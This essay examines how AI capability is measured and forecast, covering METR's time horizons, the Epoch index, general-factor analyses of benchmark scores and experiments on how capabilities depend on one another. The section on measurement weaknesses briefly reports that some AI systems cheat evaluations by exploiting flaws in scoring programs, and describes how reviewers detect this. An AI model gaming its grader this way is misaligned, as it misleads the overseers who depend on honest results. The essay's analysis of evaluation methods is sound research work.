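The 80% figure isn't an independent measurement either, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. As a result, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, took the results of the later Claude Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Without those failures, the curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% sooner, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. The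 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

The slope of 0.58 is probably a little too shallow, because METR's program included a term that penalised steep slopes until March 2026. Removing that term lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%.

### Estimating capability and difficulty together

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does not use human timings. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains its method. The method uses the same logistic equation, but *P* is a system's score on a whole benchmark, *D* is that benchmark's difficulty, and each benchmark has its own slope. It estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once.

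This allows comparisons between systems that never took the same test. Suppose, for simplicity, that every slope is 1. System X takes only the first benchmark and scores 50%. System Z scores 73% on it, so Z is one unit above X. Z scores 50% on a second benchmark, so that benchmark is one unit harder than the first. System Y takes only the second benchmark and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above Z and two above X.

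No set of values fits every real score exactly, so a computer searches for the set with the smallest squared errors. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero. It has no natural unit either, so they fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index is a rescaled version of this scale.

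On the unscaled version of the index, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 a year. These scores are hard to interpret on their own, so Ho and colleagues compared them with METR's time horizons. The estimated capabilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Their conversion formula gives horizons of about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5, close to METR's estimates. This agreement is encouraging because the index includes many tests outside METR's suite and doesn't use data on how long tasks take humans.

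The method tends to overestimate the difficulty of new benchmarks, because few systems have yet done well on them. Its single number also doesn't capture specialisation. For example, Claude models scored higher than predicted on a coding benchmark and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. How to calculate the index is a separate question from whether one general factor can account for most of AI systems' scores.

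### The latest values

METR's current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on it. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also published estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

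The doubling time depends on the period measured. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. METR calculated these figures before correcting the slope, and the 89-day figure is based on fairly few systems.

Epoch's index has more room to measure further gains. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) gives the OpenAI model of that name a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023. Epoch estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Individual companies may be improving faster. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a METR investigation from November 2026, which found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence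 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That figure is based on Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models. On a single scale, this acceleration does not change the order of tasks.

METR has also begun to replace its saturated tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new evaluations of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. However, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work that needs judgement may therefore be harder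 for machines than coding work of the same length. If so, a task's length alone is not enough to place it on the scale.

### Where the measurements are weak

METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty. On the original suite, the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Moving to the 1.1 suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered one GPT-4 version's by 57%. METR had added tasks, revised some existing tasks and human completion times, and changed the software that ran the tests, but it attributes most of the difference to the tasks and to chance.

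The shortage is worst among long tasks. Only 31 tasks in the 1.1 suite take eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for just five of them. None takes more than 30 hours. A few tasks can therefore greatly change a leading system's estimated time horizon. Excluding publicly available tasks cuts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because it did unusually well on a handful of public research-engineering problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February 2026.

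Human times are also noisy. METR's analysis suggests that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true value. The longest estimates are likely to be too high, because overestimating a task's length makes it more likely to rank among the longest. Correcting for this might reduce Claude Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

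Some systems also cheat, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task. METR searches for suspicious runs with software and by hand, and several people review them before it finalizes the scores. These decisions can change the horizon a lot because the curve is so shallow. If a system passes half its attempts at eight-hour tasks, but reviewers find that one in five of those passes was a cheat and count them as failures, the success rate falls to 40%. If the slope stays at 0.58, a curve through the new point puts the horizon at four hours instead of eight.

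### Does human time measure difficulty for machines?

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. This is broadly true on METR's own suite, where Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the premise more closely. They estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for machines from the results of 26 AI systems, and fitted a flexible curve relating this difficulty to human time. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that a 30-minute task was barely harder for the systems than a two-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,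 although METR's chart shows both as tenfold increases. The flexible curve also predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight line did.

Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.996). METR's numbers may therefore be a good guide to capability on this suite even where their conversion to human time is wrong.

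Tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If length alone set the difficulty, its success rate would have been near 50% on each task. Knowing only a task's length therefore helps far more in predicting how GPT-5 will do on a batch of tasks of similar length than in predicting how it will do on that one.

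The same variation helps explain why the curve is so shallow. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Toby Ord, 2025) examines the possibility that a system has a fixed chance of failing for each minute a task would take a person, which would give its success rate a half-life. The 80% horizon would then always be about a third of the 50% horizon, so Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes instead of 27. Under this simple model, length alone is not enough to explain the failures on short tasks. Ord also notes that some tasks are quick for people but hard for AI, and that others are the reverse.

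The premise holds less well on some other collections of tasks. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices. Price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, but OpenAI found that it did not correlate with a model's success. METR acknowledges this result in its note on limitations but does not explain it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos, and that Mertens and colleagues later found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore estimates horizons separately for areas such as self-driving and computer use.

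"Human time" also depends on who is timed. When Kwa and colleagues timed repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5–18 times as long as the people who maintained it. The AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new freelancer than by an experienced employee, who might finish the same job in 20 minutes.

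METR concedes that human time is a "very imperfect proxy" for difficulty, but its main defence is that the trend matters more than any single horizon. This is a good defence against errors that multiply every horizon by the same factor. If every horizon is ten times too long, each point on the chart moves up by the same distance and the doubling time doesn't change. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, supports this defence. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, while systematic errors could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

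The defence is weaker if the error changes along the scale. METR notes that misjudging the length of the long tasks, most of which nobody has timed, could distort its estimate of how much progress accelerated in 2025. Even if the trend is accurate for METR's suite, it may not hold for other tasks. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR has long warned that its tasks are less messy than ordinary work, though Kwa and colleagues found similar rates of progress on the messier and less messy halves of their suite.

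Future forecasts may rely less on timing people. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates difficulty from AI systems' results and then calibrates it to human completion times, so researchers can predict how long new tasks would take people without another human study. This would make the scale easier to extend, but the calibration still has to hold for the new tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the roughly straight relationship will continue beyond 30 hours. The horizon could rise from days to weeks after a modest gain in capability if the relationship flattens again, or barely rise after large gains if it steepens.

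## Whether AI systems' scores fit one scale

The time horizon and the Epoch index each reduce an AI system to a single number. That loses little information only if systems that do well on one test also do well on the rest. Researchers check this with principal component analysis and factor analysis, two statistical methods that psychologists have long applied to human test scores. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying ability, *g*, to explain it. Recent studies find an even stronger pattern among AI systems, but its cause is much less clear. The cause affects whether the pattern is evidence for a milestone sequence.

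### How the methods work

Suppose that five AI systems take three bookkeeping tests, each with a maximum score of 100.

| System | Reading documents | Matching records | Telephoning suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| 4 | 70 | 50 | 90 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 | 70 |

Two tests have a correlation of 1 if their scores rise together in exact proportion, and 0 if their scores show no tendency to rise together. Here reading correlates at 0.8 with each of the other tests, while matching and telephoning correlate at 0.7 with each other.

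Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of tests on which the systems differ most. In this table the weights are almost equal, so this combination, the first component, is close to the average score. It accounts for 84% of the variance, which measures how much the systems differ across all three tests. The second component accounts for another 10% and contrasts matching records with telephoning. System 4 is at one end because it telephones much better than it matches records, and Systems 3 and 5 are at the other.

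When the tests all correlate about equally, the first component's share of the variance is roughly

*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*

where *r* is the average correlation and *k* the number of tests. With *r* = 0.767 and *k* = 3 this gives 84%. The share is therefore mostly a restatement of the average correlation. It also has a floor, since three completely unrelated tests would still give a first component with a third of the variance.

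Factor analysis makes the stronger assumption that each score is the sum of a part the tests share and a part specific to one test. A test's *loading* is its correlation with the shared factor, and if there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.96 for reading and 0.84 for each of the other two tests reproduce the correlations in the table. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for, which is about 91% for reading and 70% for each of the others, or 77% overall. Because there is only one factor, it also accounts for 100% of the *common* variance, the part that the tests share. The same fifteen scores can therefore produce a headline figure of 84%, 77% or 100%.

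Researchers often use *parallel analysis* to decide how many dimensions to keep. They generate many tables of random scores for the same number of systems and tests, and keep a dimension only if it accounts for more variance than its counterpart in 95% of the random tables.

### One large dimension

A 2023 analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks found three factors, identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The factors related differently to model size, so a change that improved one ability might weaken another. Three 2026 studies instead found a single dominant dimension.

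In three 2026 studies, a single factor or component accounted for most of the variance in AI models' benchmark scores. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten common benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations (models at particular settings, such as high or low reasoning effort) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. The first component accounted for 79% of the variance. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the highest figure, 90%, using complete scores for 19 models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate-level science. The first component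 of a set of human tests typically accounts for 40–60%.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scores all came from separate sources, since the first two studies both used scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a public leaderboard. The number of dimensions also depends on the sample and the rule for counting. Zhu cites one study that found eight factors in 60 models using looser rules than parallel analysis. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied parallel analysis to 4,395 models on 19 sets of reasoning puzzles and kept five factors, although one of them accounted for 72% of the common variance. Small factors pass parallel analysis more easily in larger samples, because random scores produce fewer strong patterns by chance. But sample size can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu's second component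 had only 0.91 times the variance of a single test, and even in an unlimited sample it would have needed more variance than a single test has.

In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied answers to individual questions rather than benchmark totals. They compared six possible structures using data on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which Kearns also used. A general factor combined with a separate factor for each of the six benchmarks gave the best balance of fit and simplicity. When predicting withheld answers, this structure ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 95% of the time, compared with 90% for a general factor alone. They conclude that the general factor is real but not enough on its own.

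### Release dates and model size

Newer AI systems tend to beat older ones at almost everything, which can make scores on different tests correlate. Height and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group of children aged four to eighteen for a similar reason, because both grow with age. To see what correlation remains without this trend, researchers predict each score from the model's release date and repeat the analysis on the differences between actual and predicted scores.

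A large general factor remains after this adjustment. In Krakauer's sample, the first component's share of the variance falls from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stay positive. Among models of the same age, those that score higher in mathematics still tend to score higher in coding. In Zhu's sample, the first factor's share of common variance falls from 74.5% to 59.6%, but there are so few models that the 95% interval for the change runs from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. Zhu also warns that the adjustment removes real progress, since later models have better data and training methods.

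Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. Size accounts for 47% of the variation in the AI models' factor scores, and adjusting for it lowers the average correlation between puzzle sets from 0.64 to 0.48. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities and each capability raises scores along an S-shaped curve. In this model, three factors replace the dominant one and account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. But a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size gives almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have split the factor. A similar transformation of Zhu's data had the opposite effect, raising the first factor's share to 92%. Kearns's model also predicted unseen puzzle sets somewhat better than the main alternative, but the difference was not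 statistically significant.

Hardy and colleagues find a middle position more plausible. The general factor rises reliably with model size, and knowledge of academic subjects improves with size beyond what the general factor explains. The parts of the scores specific to graduate-level science questions and to a set of difficult reasoning tasks hardly grow with size, so larger models do better on those tests mainly because they are better in general.

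### Is paid work a separate dimension?

An important question for a roadmap to general AI is whether tests of economically useful work measure something that academic tests miss. Four of Zhu's 12 benchmarks imitate such work. In one, GDPval, judges compare the results of tasks taken from paid professions. In another, models carry out banking procedures in several steps. Zhu set the hypotheses and their pass marks before collecting the data.

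| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| The first factor holds over 50% of common variance | Supported (74.5%) |
| Release date accounts for at least 30% of the variation in that factor, and more than in any other | Supported (50.5%) |
| Adjusting for date lowers its share by at least 15 points | Failed (14.9 points) |
| After the adjustment, the four work benchmarks form a factor of their own | Failed |
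| Several factors predict work scores better than one general index | Supported with linear methods, reversed with decision trees |

The failure over release dates was extremely narrow and depends on how one counts models. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the drop was 24 points. It matters more that the work benchmarks did not form their own factor, because this appears to contradict the last result.

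That last result comes from a test in which Zhu removed one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks, testing each prediction on models that had not been used to fit it. A simple average of the eleven accounted for 77% of the variance in the missing scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain was small, but the interval around it excluded zero, and predictions improved clearly for three of the four work benchmarks individually.

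The two tests disagree partly because they measure different things and have different thresholds. In a sample of this size, a second component needed 1.57 units of variance to count as a separate dimension, and it had 0.91. The prediction test only required a small, consistent reduction in error. Using three factors also improved predictions for most of the academic benchmarks, so the extra information is not specific to paid work. When each work benchmark was predicted, the other three were still among the predictors, and Zhu acknowledges that removing all four at once would be a sharper test. Until someone does this, the result shows that one index misses some of the structure in the scores, but it does not show that paid work needs a separate capability.

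Zhu extracted three factors anyway, and they had recognisable themes: using tools to complete tasks, academic knowledge, and hard reasoning in physics. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, described a related contrast in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). After accounting for general capability, he found a second dimension, which he jokingly named "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models were at one end of it because they were relatively good at agentic tasks and relatively weak at vision and mathematics. This dimension may partly reflect what a company chooses to train its models for, in which case it could change if the company's priorities change.

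### Has the general factor weakened?

Krakauer argues that AI systems have become more specialised. The first component explained 92% of the variance on his five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. He suggests that developers had all been relying on larger models and more data, and then began to take different approaches.

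The 64% figure comes from only four models, too few for parallel analysis, and Krakauer says the data cannot confirm a second factor. The fall from 92% to 77% is based on seven models in each period, so one or two unusual models could account for much of it.

Another, simpler explanation is that the systems differ less in overall ability. Removing the two weakest systems from the bookkeeping table lowers the first component's share from 84% to 50%, although the other systems' scores are unchanged. The two weak systems did badly on every task, which kept the correlations between tasks high. Among the remaining three, matching and telephoning have a correlation of −0.5. Something similar happens when models' scores approach the top of a benchmark. The average score in Krakauer's sample rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which leaves less room for large differences in overall ability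 and makes small differences in profile more visible.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component and finds that seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this as evidence that models trade one ability for another, but the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. If five benchmarks have equal weight in the first component, a model's remaining scores must add up to zero, so the average correlation must be about −0.25. The individual pairs are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with coding, which hints at two groups of abilities beneath the general factor.

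The fall that comes from removing weak systems matters to forecasters whatever its explanation, because milestones depend on the best few systems. Among those, a single number is a poorer guide than it appears to be in a sample running from GPT-3.5 to the present.

### Where scores come apart

Scores on some pairs of tests are only weakly correlated, even across a wide range of models. In Krakauer's data, the correlation between coding and a hard test of general knowledge is 0.04. Kearns finds a correlation of 0.11 between judging whether sentences about sport are plausible and working out who is lying in a logic puzzle.

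Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, working memory and switching between rules. The models' overall results correlated strongly with their average on standard benchmarks (0.86), but their scores on abstract patterns shown as images barely did (0.09). With at most ten models, the true value of that second correlation could still be moderate. Volunteers found the patterns harder as text than other people had found them as images, while models did better on text across all three tests. A difficulty scale based on people would therefore put some of these tasks in the wrong order for models.

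Training may also improve one ability while weakening another. Hardy and colleagues find that models tuned to follow instructions did much better on the part of the scores specific to instruction-following, but worse on the part specific to puzzles written as stories. The decline varied considerably between samples of questions, so the trade-off is only a possibility.

METR's July 2025 comparison of time horizons across domains shows how such differences develop over time. The best models then had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and METR's own software tasks, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. On tasks that required using a computer by looking at its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly,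 with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. METR cautioned that the data for any single domain were noisy. The horizon lengths are also now well out of date.

The growth rates still help in choosing a model of progress. If software and computer use both double every four months, a gap of 40 to 100 times is a constant delay of about two years. A forecaster could put both on one scale and mark computer use as harder. This doesn't work for self-driving, which doubles every 20 months, because any faster domain that starts behind it will overtake it. The order of milestones then depends on where each domain starts and how fast it moves, so a forecaster needs more than one overall speed.

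### What a dominant factor can and cannot show

Because one factor dominates, someone who knows a model's average on eleven benchmarks can make a good guess at its score on a twelfth of the same general kind. An index such as Epoch's is a reasonable summary for making such guesses, but it can't reliably show which of two closely matched systems is better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average rank correlation of 0.79 in Zhu's sample implies that two randomly chosen systems will rank in opposite orders on two typical tests about one time in five.

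The factor cannot show the order of milestones, because both methods normally begin by rescaling every test to the same average, which removes any information about which tests are harder. If every system in the bookkeeping table scored ten points lower on matching records, the correlations and the first component would not change, but the first system to reach a given pass mark on that test might appear later. A milestone sequence requires stable difficulties as well as a single dimension, and a high share of variance is evidence only for the single dimension.

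The factor also does not show that one capability depends on another. Suppose twelve capabilities are unrelated except that more computing power improves them all. If each has a correlation of 0.88 with computing power, any two will have a correlation of about 0.77, and the first component will explain 79% of the variance, the same figure Zhu found. Yet a developer could remove any one of these capabilities without affecting the other eleven.

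Psychologists have argued over the same problem for a century, and Krakauer describes several of their explanations for *g*. Spearman proposed one underlying ability. Godfrey Thomson replied that different tests draw on overlapping sets of small skills, which would make their scores correlate without any general ability. According to a later theory, mutualism, abilities help each other grow. Each explanation has a counterpart in AI. Greater scale could improve everything at once, two benchmarks could both require careful reading, or better coding could help a model learn mathematics. All three would produce positive correlations, but only the last involves one capability directly supporting another.

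Kearns's results show how a common cause, model scale, could produce a fixed order of capabilities. His first group, which includes counting objects and reading simple tables, improves in fairly small models. The second involves logical deduction and recognising sarcasm, and appears in larger models. The third requires keeping track of changes over several steps, and appears mostly in the largest models. The results would look the same whether each group made the next possible or the groups were independent and needed different amounts of scale.

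The samples also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Hardy and colleagues point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are modified or merged versions of a few original models, so a trait of one original can appear hundreds of times. The identity of the submitter accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores on that leaderboard, twice as much as the model's architecture. Even competing companies train their models on much of the same internet text and try to do well on the same benchmarks. If developers all work on coding and mathematics at the same time, scores in both will rise together whether or not progress in either helps the other.

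Finally, the tests cover a narrow range of work. Zhu left out the only benchmark that used images because too few models had a score on it, although Haznitrama and colleagues found that models were weakest on images. None of these studies tests a robot's ability to handle objects, and their samples consist of language models. Specialized systems such as AlphaFold and Waymo's car are missing because they can't take the same tests. If they could, their scores would weaken the general factor considerably, because each system excels at one task and can't do most of the others. The factor therefore describes how abilities vary among general-purpose systems.

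## What it means for one capability to depend on another

An arrow from one capability to another in a dependency graph means that improving or removing the first, with everything else unchanged, would affect the second. Scores that rise together are not enough to show this. At least four relations can underlie such an arrow or be mistaken for one, and each would lead to a different result if a researcher intervened.

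### Four relations behind one arrow

| Relation | Bakery example | Intervention that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| *Containment*: one task includes another as a step | Closing the accounts includes matching invoices | Give the system a correct set of matches and see whether it can now close the accounts |
| *Transfer*: learning one skill makes another easier to learn | Practice at reading receipts helps a model learn to match invoices | Train two copies of a model equally long, but let only one practise reading |
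| *Common cause*: one change improves both | A larger model is better at both matching and telephoning | Keep the size fixed, train only telephoning, and see whether matching stays the same |
| *Supply*: one capability provides tools, data or research for another | A system that programs well writes the software that a second system uses to match invoices | Withhold the software and measure how much longer the second system takes to develop |

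These differences matter to a forecaster because they determine how a delay in one capability affects another. If closing the accounts includes matching, a delay in matching also delays closing the accounts unless someone finds a way around that step. If one skill makes another easier to learn, a delay in the first only means that developers need more examples to teach the second directly. If telephoning and matching improve together because of a common cause, a problem specific to telephoning doesn't affect matching. If one capability supplies the software or training data used to develop another, people can often write that software or data instead.

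When dependence means supply, the graph can also show two capabilities reinforcing each other without forming a forbidden cycle. Suppose this year's coding systems help to build next year's reasoning systems, which help to build better coding systems the year after. If the graph has a separate entry for each year's version of a capability, every arrow points forward in time.

### Why order alone proves none of them

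If every AI system so far could read receipts before it could match invoices, any of the four relations might explain that order. But reading receipts might also just be easier, with no connection between the two skills.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn one skill before another without the first being a prerequisite for the second. They trained an image generator on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. To draw them, the model had to control colour and size separately, and neither skill involves the other. The model learned to control colour sooner when the red and blue differed more, and size sooner when the large and small circles differed more, so the order depended on which difference was more obvious in the training pictures. Anyone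 who repeatedly trained the model on very different colours and similar sizes would see colour come first, and could easily mistake it for a prerequisite for size.

When a model first shows a capability can also be a poor guide to when that capability formed. Park and colleagues got the model to draw small blue circles by directly changing its internal activity, well before it would do so on request. The order in which two capabilities appear could therefore differ from the order in which they formed.

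Language models acquire simple skills in a fairly regular order too. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested saved copies of open models from different points in their training. Their 91 tasks included 38 composites, made by joining simpler tasks, such as turning "run" into "running" and then into capitals. They dated each task by when a model first exceeded 80% accuracy. Across 45 pairs of models, the orders had an average rank correlation of 0.81, even though some of the models had trained on very different data. (When they used a fraction of each model's own best score as the pass mark, the correlations fell substantially.)

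In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task arrived no earlier than either of the two tasks it was made from. In 19 it arrived before one of them, and in three before both. This broadly fits the idea that composites need their parts, but it doesn't distinguish containment, where the composite includes the parts, from transfer, where learning the parts helps the model learn the combination. If a composite succeeds only when two independent parts do, and each part works 85% of the time, the composite works 72% of the time. Both parts have then passed the 80% mark and the composite hasn't, whether or not there was any transfer. A sharper test would check whether composites follow their own parts more reliably than they follow unrelated tasks of similar difficulty. Liu and colleagues stress that their links describe how they built the tasks, not what happens inside a model.

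Records of work have the same limitation. *SE-GoS* (2026) describes a method for building a graph of skills from the actions of AI agents, and notes that "order by itself does not separate a prerequisite from a convention". For example, a bookkeeper may always open the post before switching on the computer. The method therefore draws a dependency arrow only if the agent succeeded and the first skill's outputs match the second skill's inputs. Only about a third of the library's 1,000 skills had listed inputs, and about a third had listed outputs. The rule produced no dependency arrows in the reported experiment.

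### Teaching the parts and teaching the whole

Training experiments provide better evidence, because researchers decide what each copy of a model practises. An early example is *Skill-it!* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023). Liu and colleagues explain that an arrow from A to B in its graphs means that training on data for A reduces the amount of data needed to learn B. This is a definition of transfer, and trainers can use the graph to decide what to teach first.

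The definition doesn't settle whether it is worthwhile to train on the helpful capability first. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples to learn matching, but only 600 if it first trains on 500 examples of reading. Reading helps with matching, but the total rises from 1,000 examples to 1,100. A fair test of a curriculum therefore has to compare equal total amounts of training.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*. Their wider project groups the internal features of language models into functional units and arranges capabilities in four layers: perception, representation, abstraction and application. To test whether lower layers support higher ones, they trained several sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, on synthetic questions. The higher-level task was two-step reasoning, which requires combining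 two facts. For example, one sentence might name a bakery's flour supplier and another the supplier's bank, and the model would have to say where the bakery's flour supplier banks. In retrieval practice, the model has to find a single fact in the text it is given, while in recall practice it has to supply a single fact it learned in training.

Some models trained only on two-step questions, while others also trained on the lower-level skills. The first group got two or three times as many two-step questions, so that the totals were equal. The models trained on both still did better.

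| Source of the facts in the two-step questions | Added practice | *t*, across comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The text in front of the model | Retrieval | 5.9 to 26.2 |
| The model's training | Recall | 6.7 to 9.1 |
| Both | Retrieval and recall | 14.6 to 42.8 |

Here *t* is the difference in average accuracy divided by the uncertainty in that difference, based on five training runs per condition. Values this high make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how large the gain is. If accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, an improvement of only two points would give a *t* of 6.3.

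This is good evidence that the lower-level skills help models learn the higher one, but it doesn't show that two-step reasoning is impossible without separate practice at retrieval. Giving another group the same amount of an unrelated easy task would also help show whether the benefit came from retrieval in particular or just from variety.

Practising the parts of a task is much less useful when it replaces practising the whole. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The problems involved data structures, which are the ways programs store information. A model might start with the list 1, 2, 3 and insert 4 at position 2, giving 1, 2, 4, 3 (programmers count positions from zero). A longer problem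 might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, giving 2, 5, 4, 3. One copy of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, practised only single operations, and another practised only sequences of operations.

Training on single operations improved accuracy on those operations but carried over poorly to sequences, whereas training on sequences improved both. The difference between the two kinds of training grew as the sequences became more complicated. Single-operation training helped slightly when a sequence repeated one operation, but little or not at all when it mixed insertions and deletions, and two other models showed the same result. The hardest problems required the model to work along separate branches and then combine the results. Every version was almost perfect at the single operations these problems required, but the accuracy of the version trained only on those operations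 quickly fell to near zero as the problems grew. The version trained on whole problems did much better, although its accuracy also declined sharply.

A sequence contains more operations than a single-step problem, so the two copies got unequal practice even though they had the same number of training updates. This difference can't easily explain the result on branching problems, because accuracy on the single operations there was already close to perfect.

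He and colleagues explain the asymmetry mathematically. Let *e* be the error rate on single operations and *F* the failure rate on sequences of *T* operations. Then

*F* ≤ *C* × *e*

where *C* measures how well the practice covers the situations that arise within a sequence. It is normally at least *T*. With 30 operations and a 1% error rate, the best available guarantee is that no more than 30% of sequences will fail. The guarantee is weaker if sequences produce situations that were rare in practice. In branching problems some situations may be missing from practice altogether, and then even perfect accuracy on single operations guarantees nothing about the whole.

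In the other direction,

*e*₁ ≤ *F*

where *e*₁ is the error rate on the first operation of a sequence. This holds if a mistake there always ruins the final answer. A system that completes 95% of sequences must therefore get at least 95% of first operations right.

Combining steps seems to be partly a skill of its own. Liu and colleagues found a sign of this when they predicted how a model's accuracy on a composite task would change during training, based on tasks that the model represents similarly internally. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 0.11 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Composite tasks evidently shared something with one another that the simple tasks lacked.

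Models can acquire some of this skill by search. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate worked solutions to puzzles in which several operations change a string of letters, then used reinforcement learning so that the models searched for solutions themselves. Searching on combined puzzles made the models as accurate at individual operations as direct teaching did, and also enabled them to solve combinations absent from training. When Kong and colleagues left one operation out of the search stage, the models had to practise combinations that included it to repair the gap, because practising it alone did not work.

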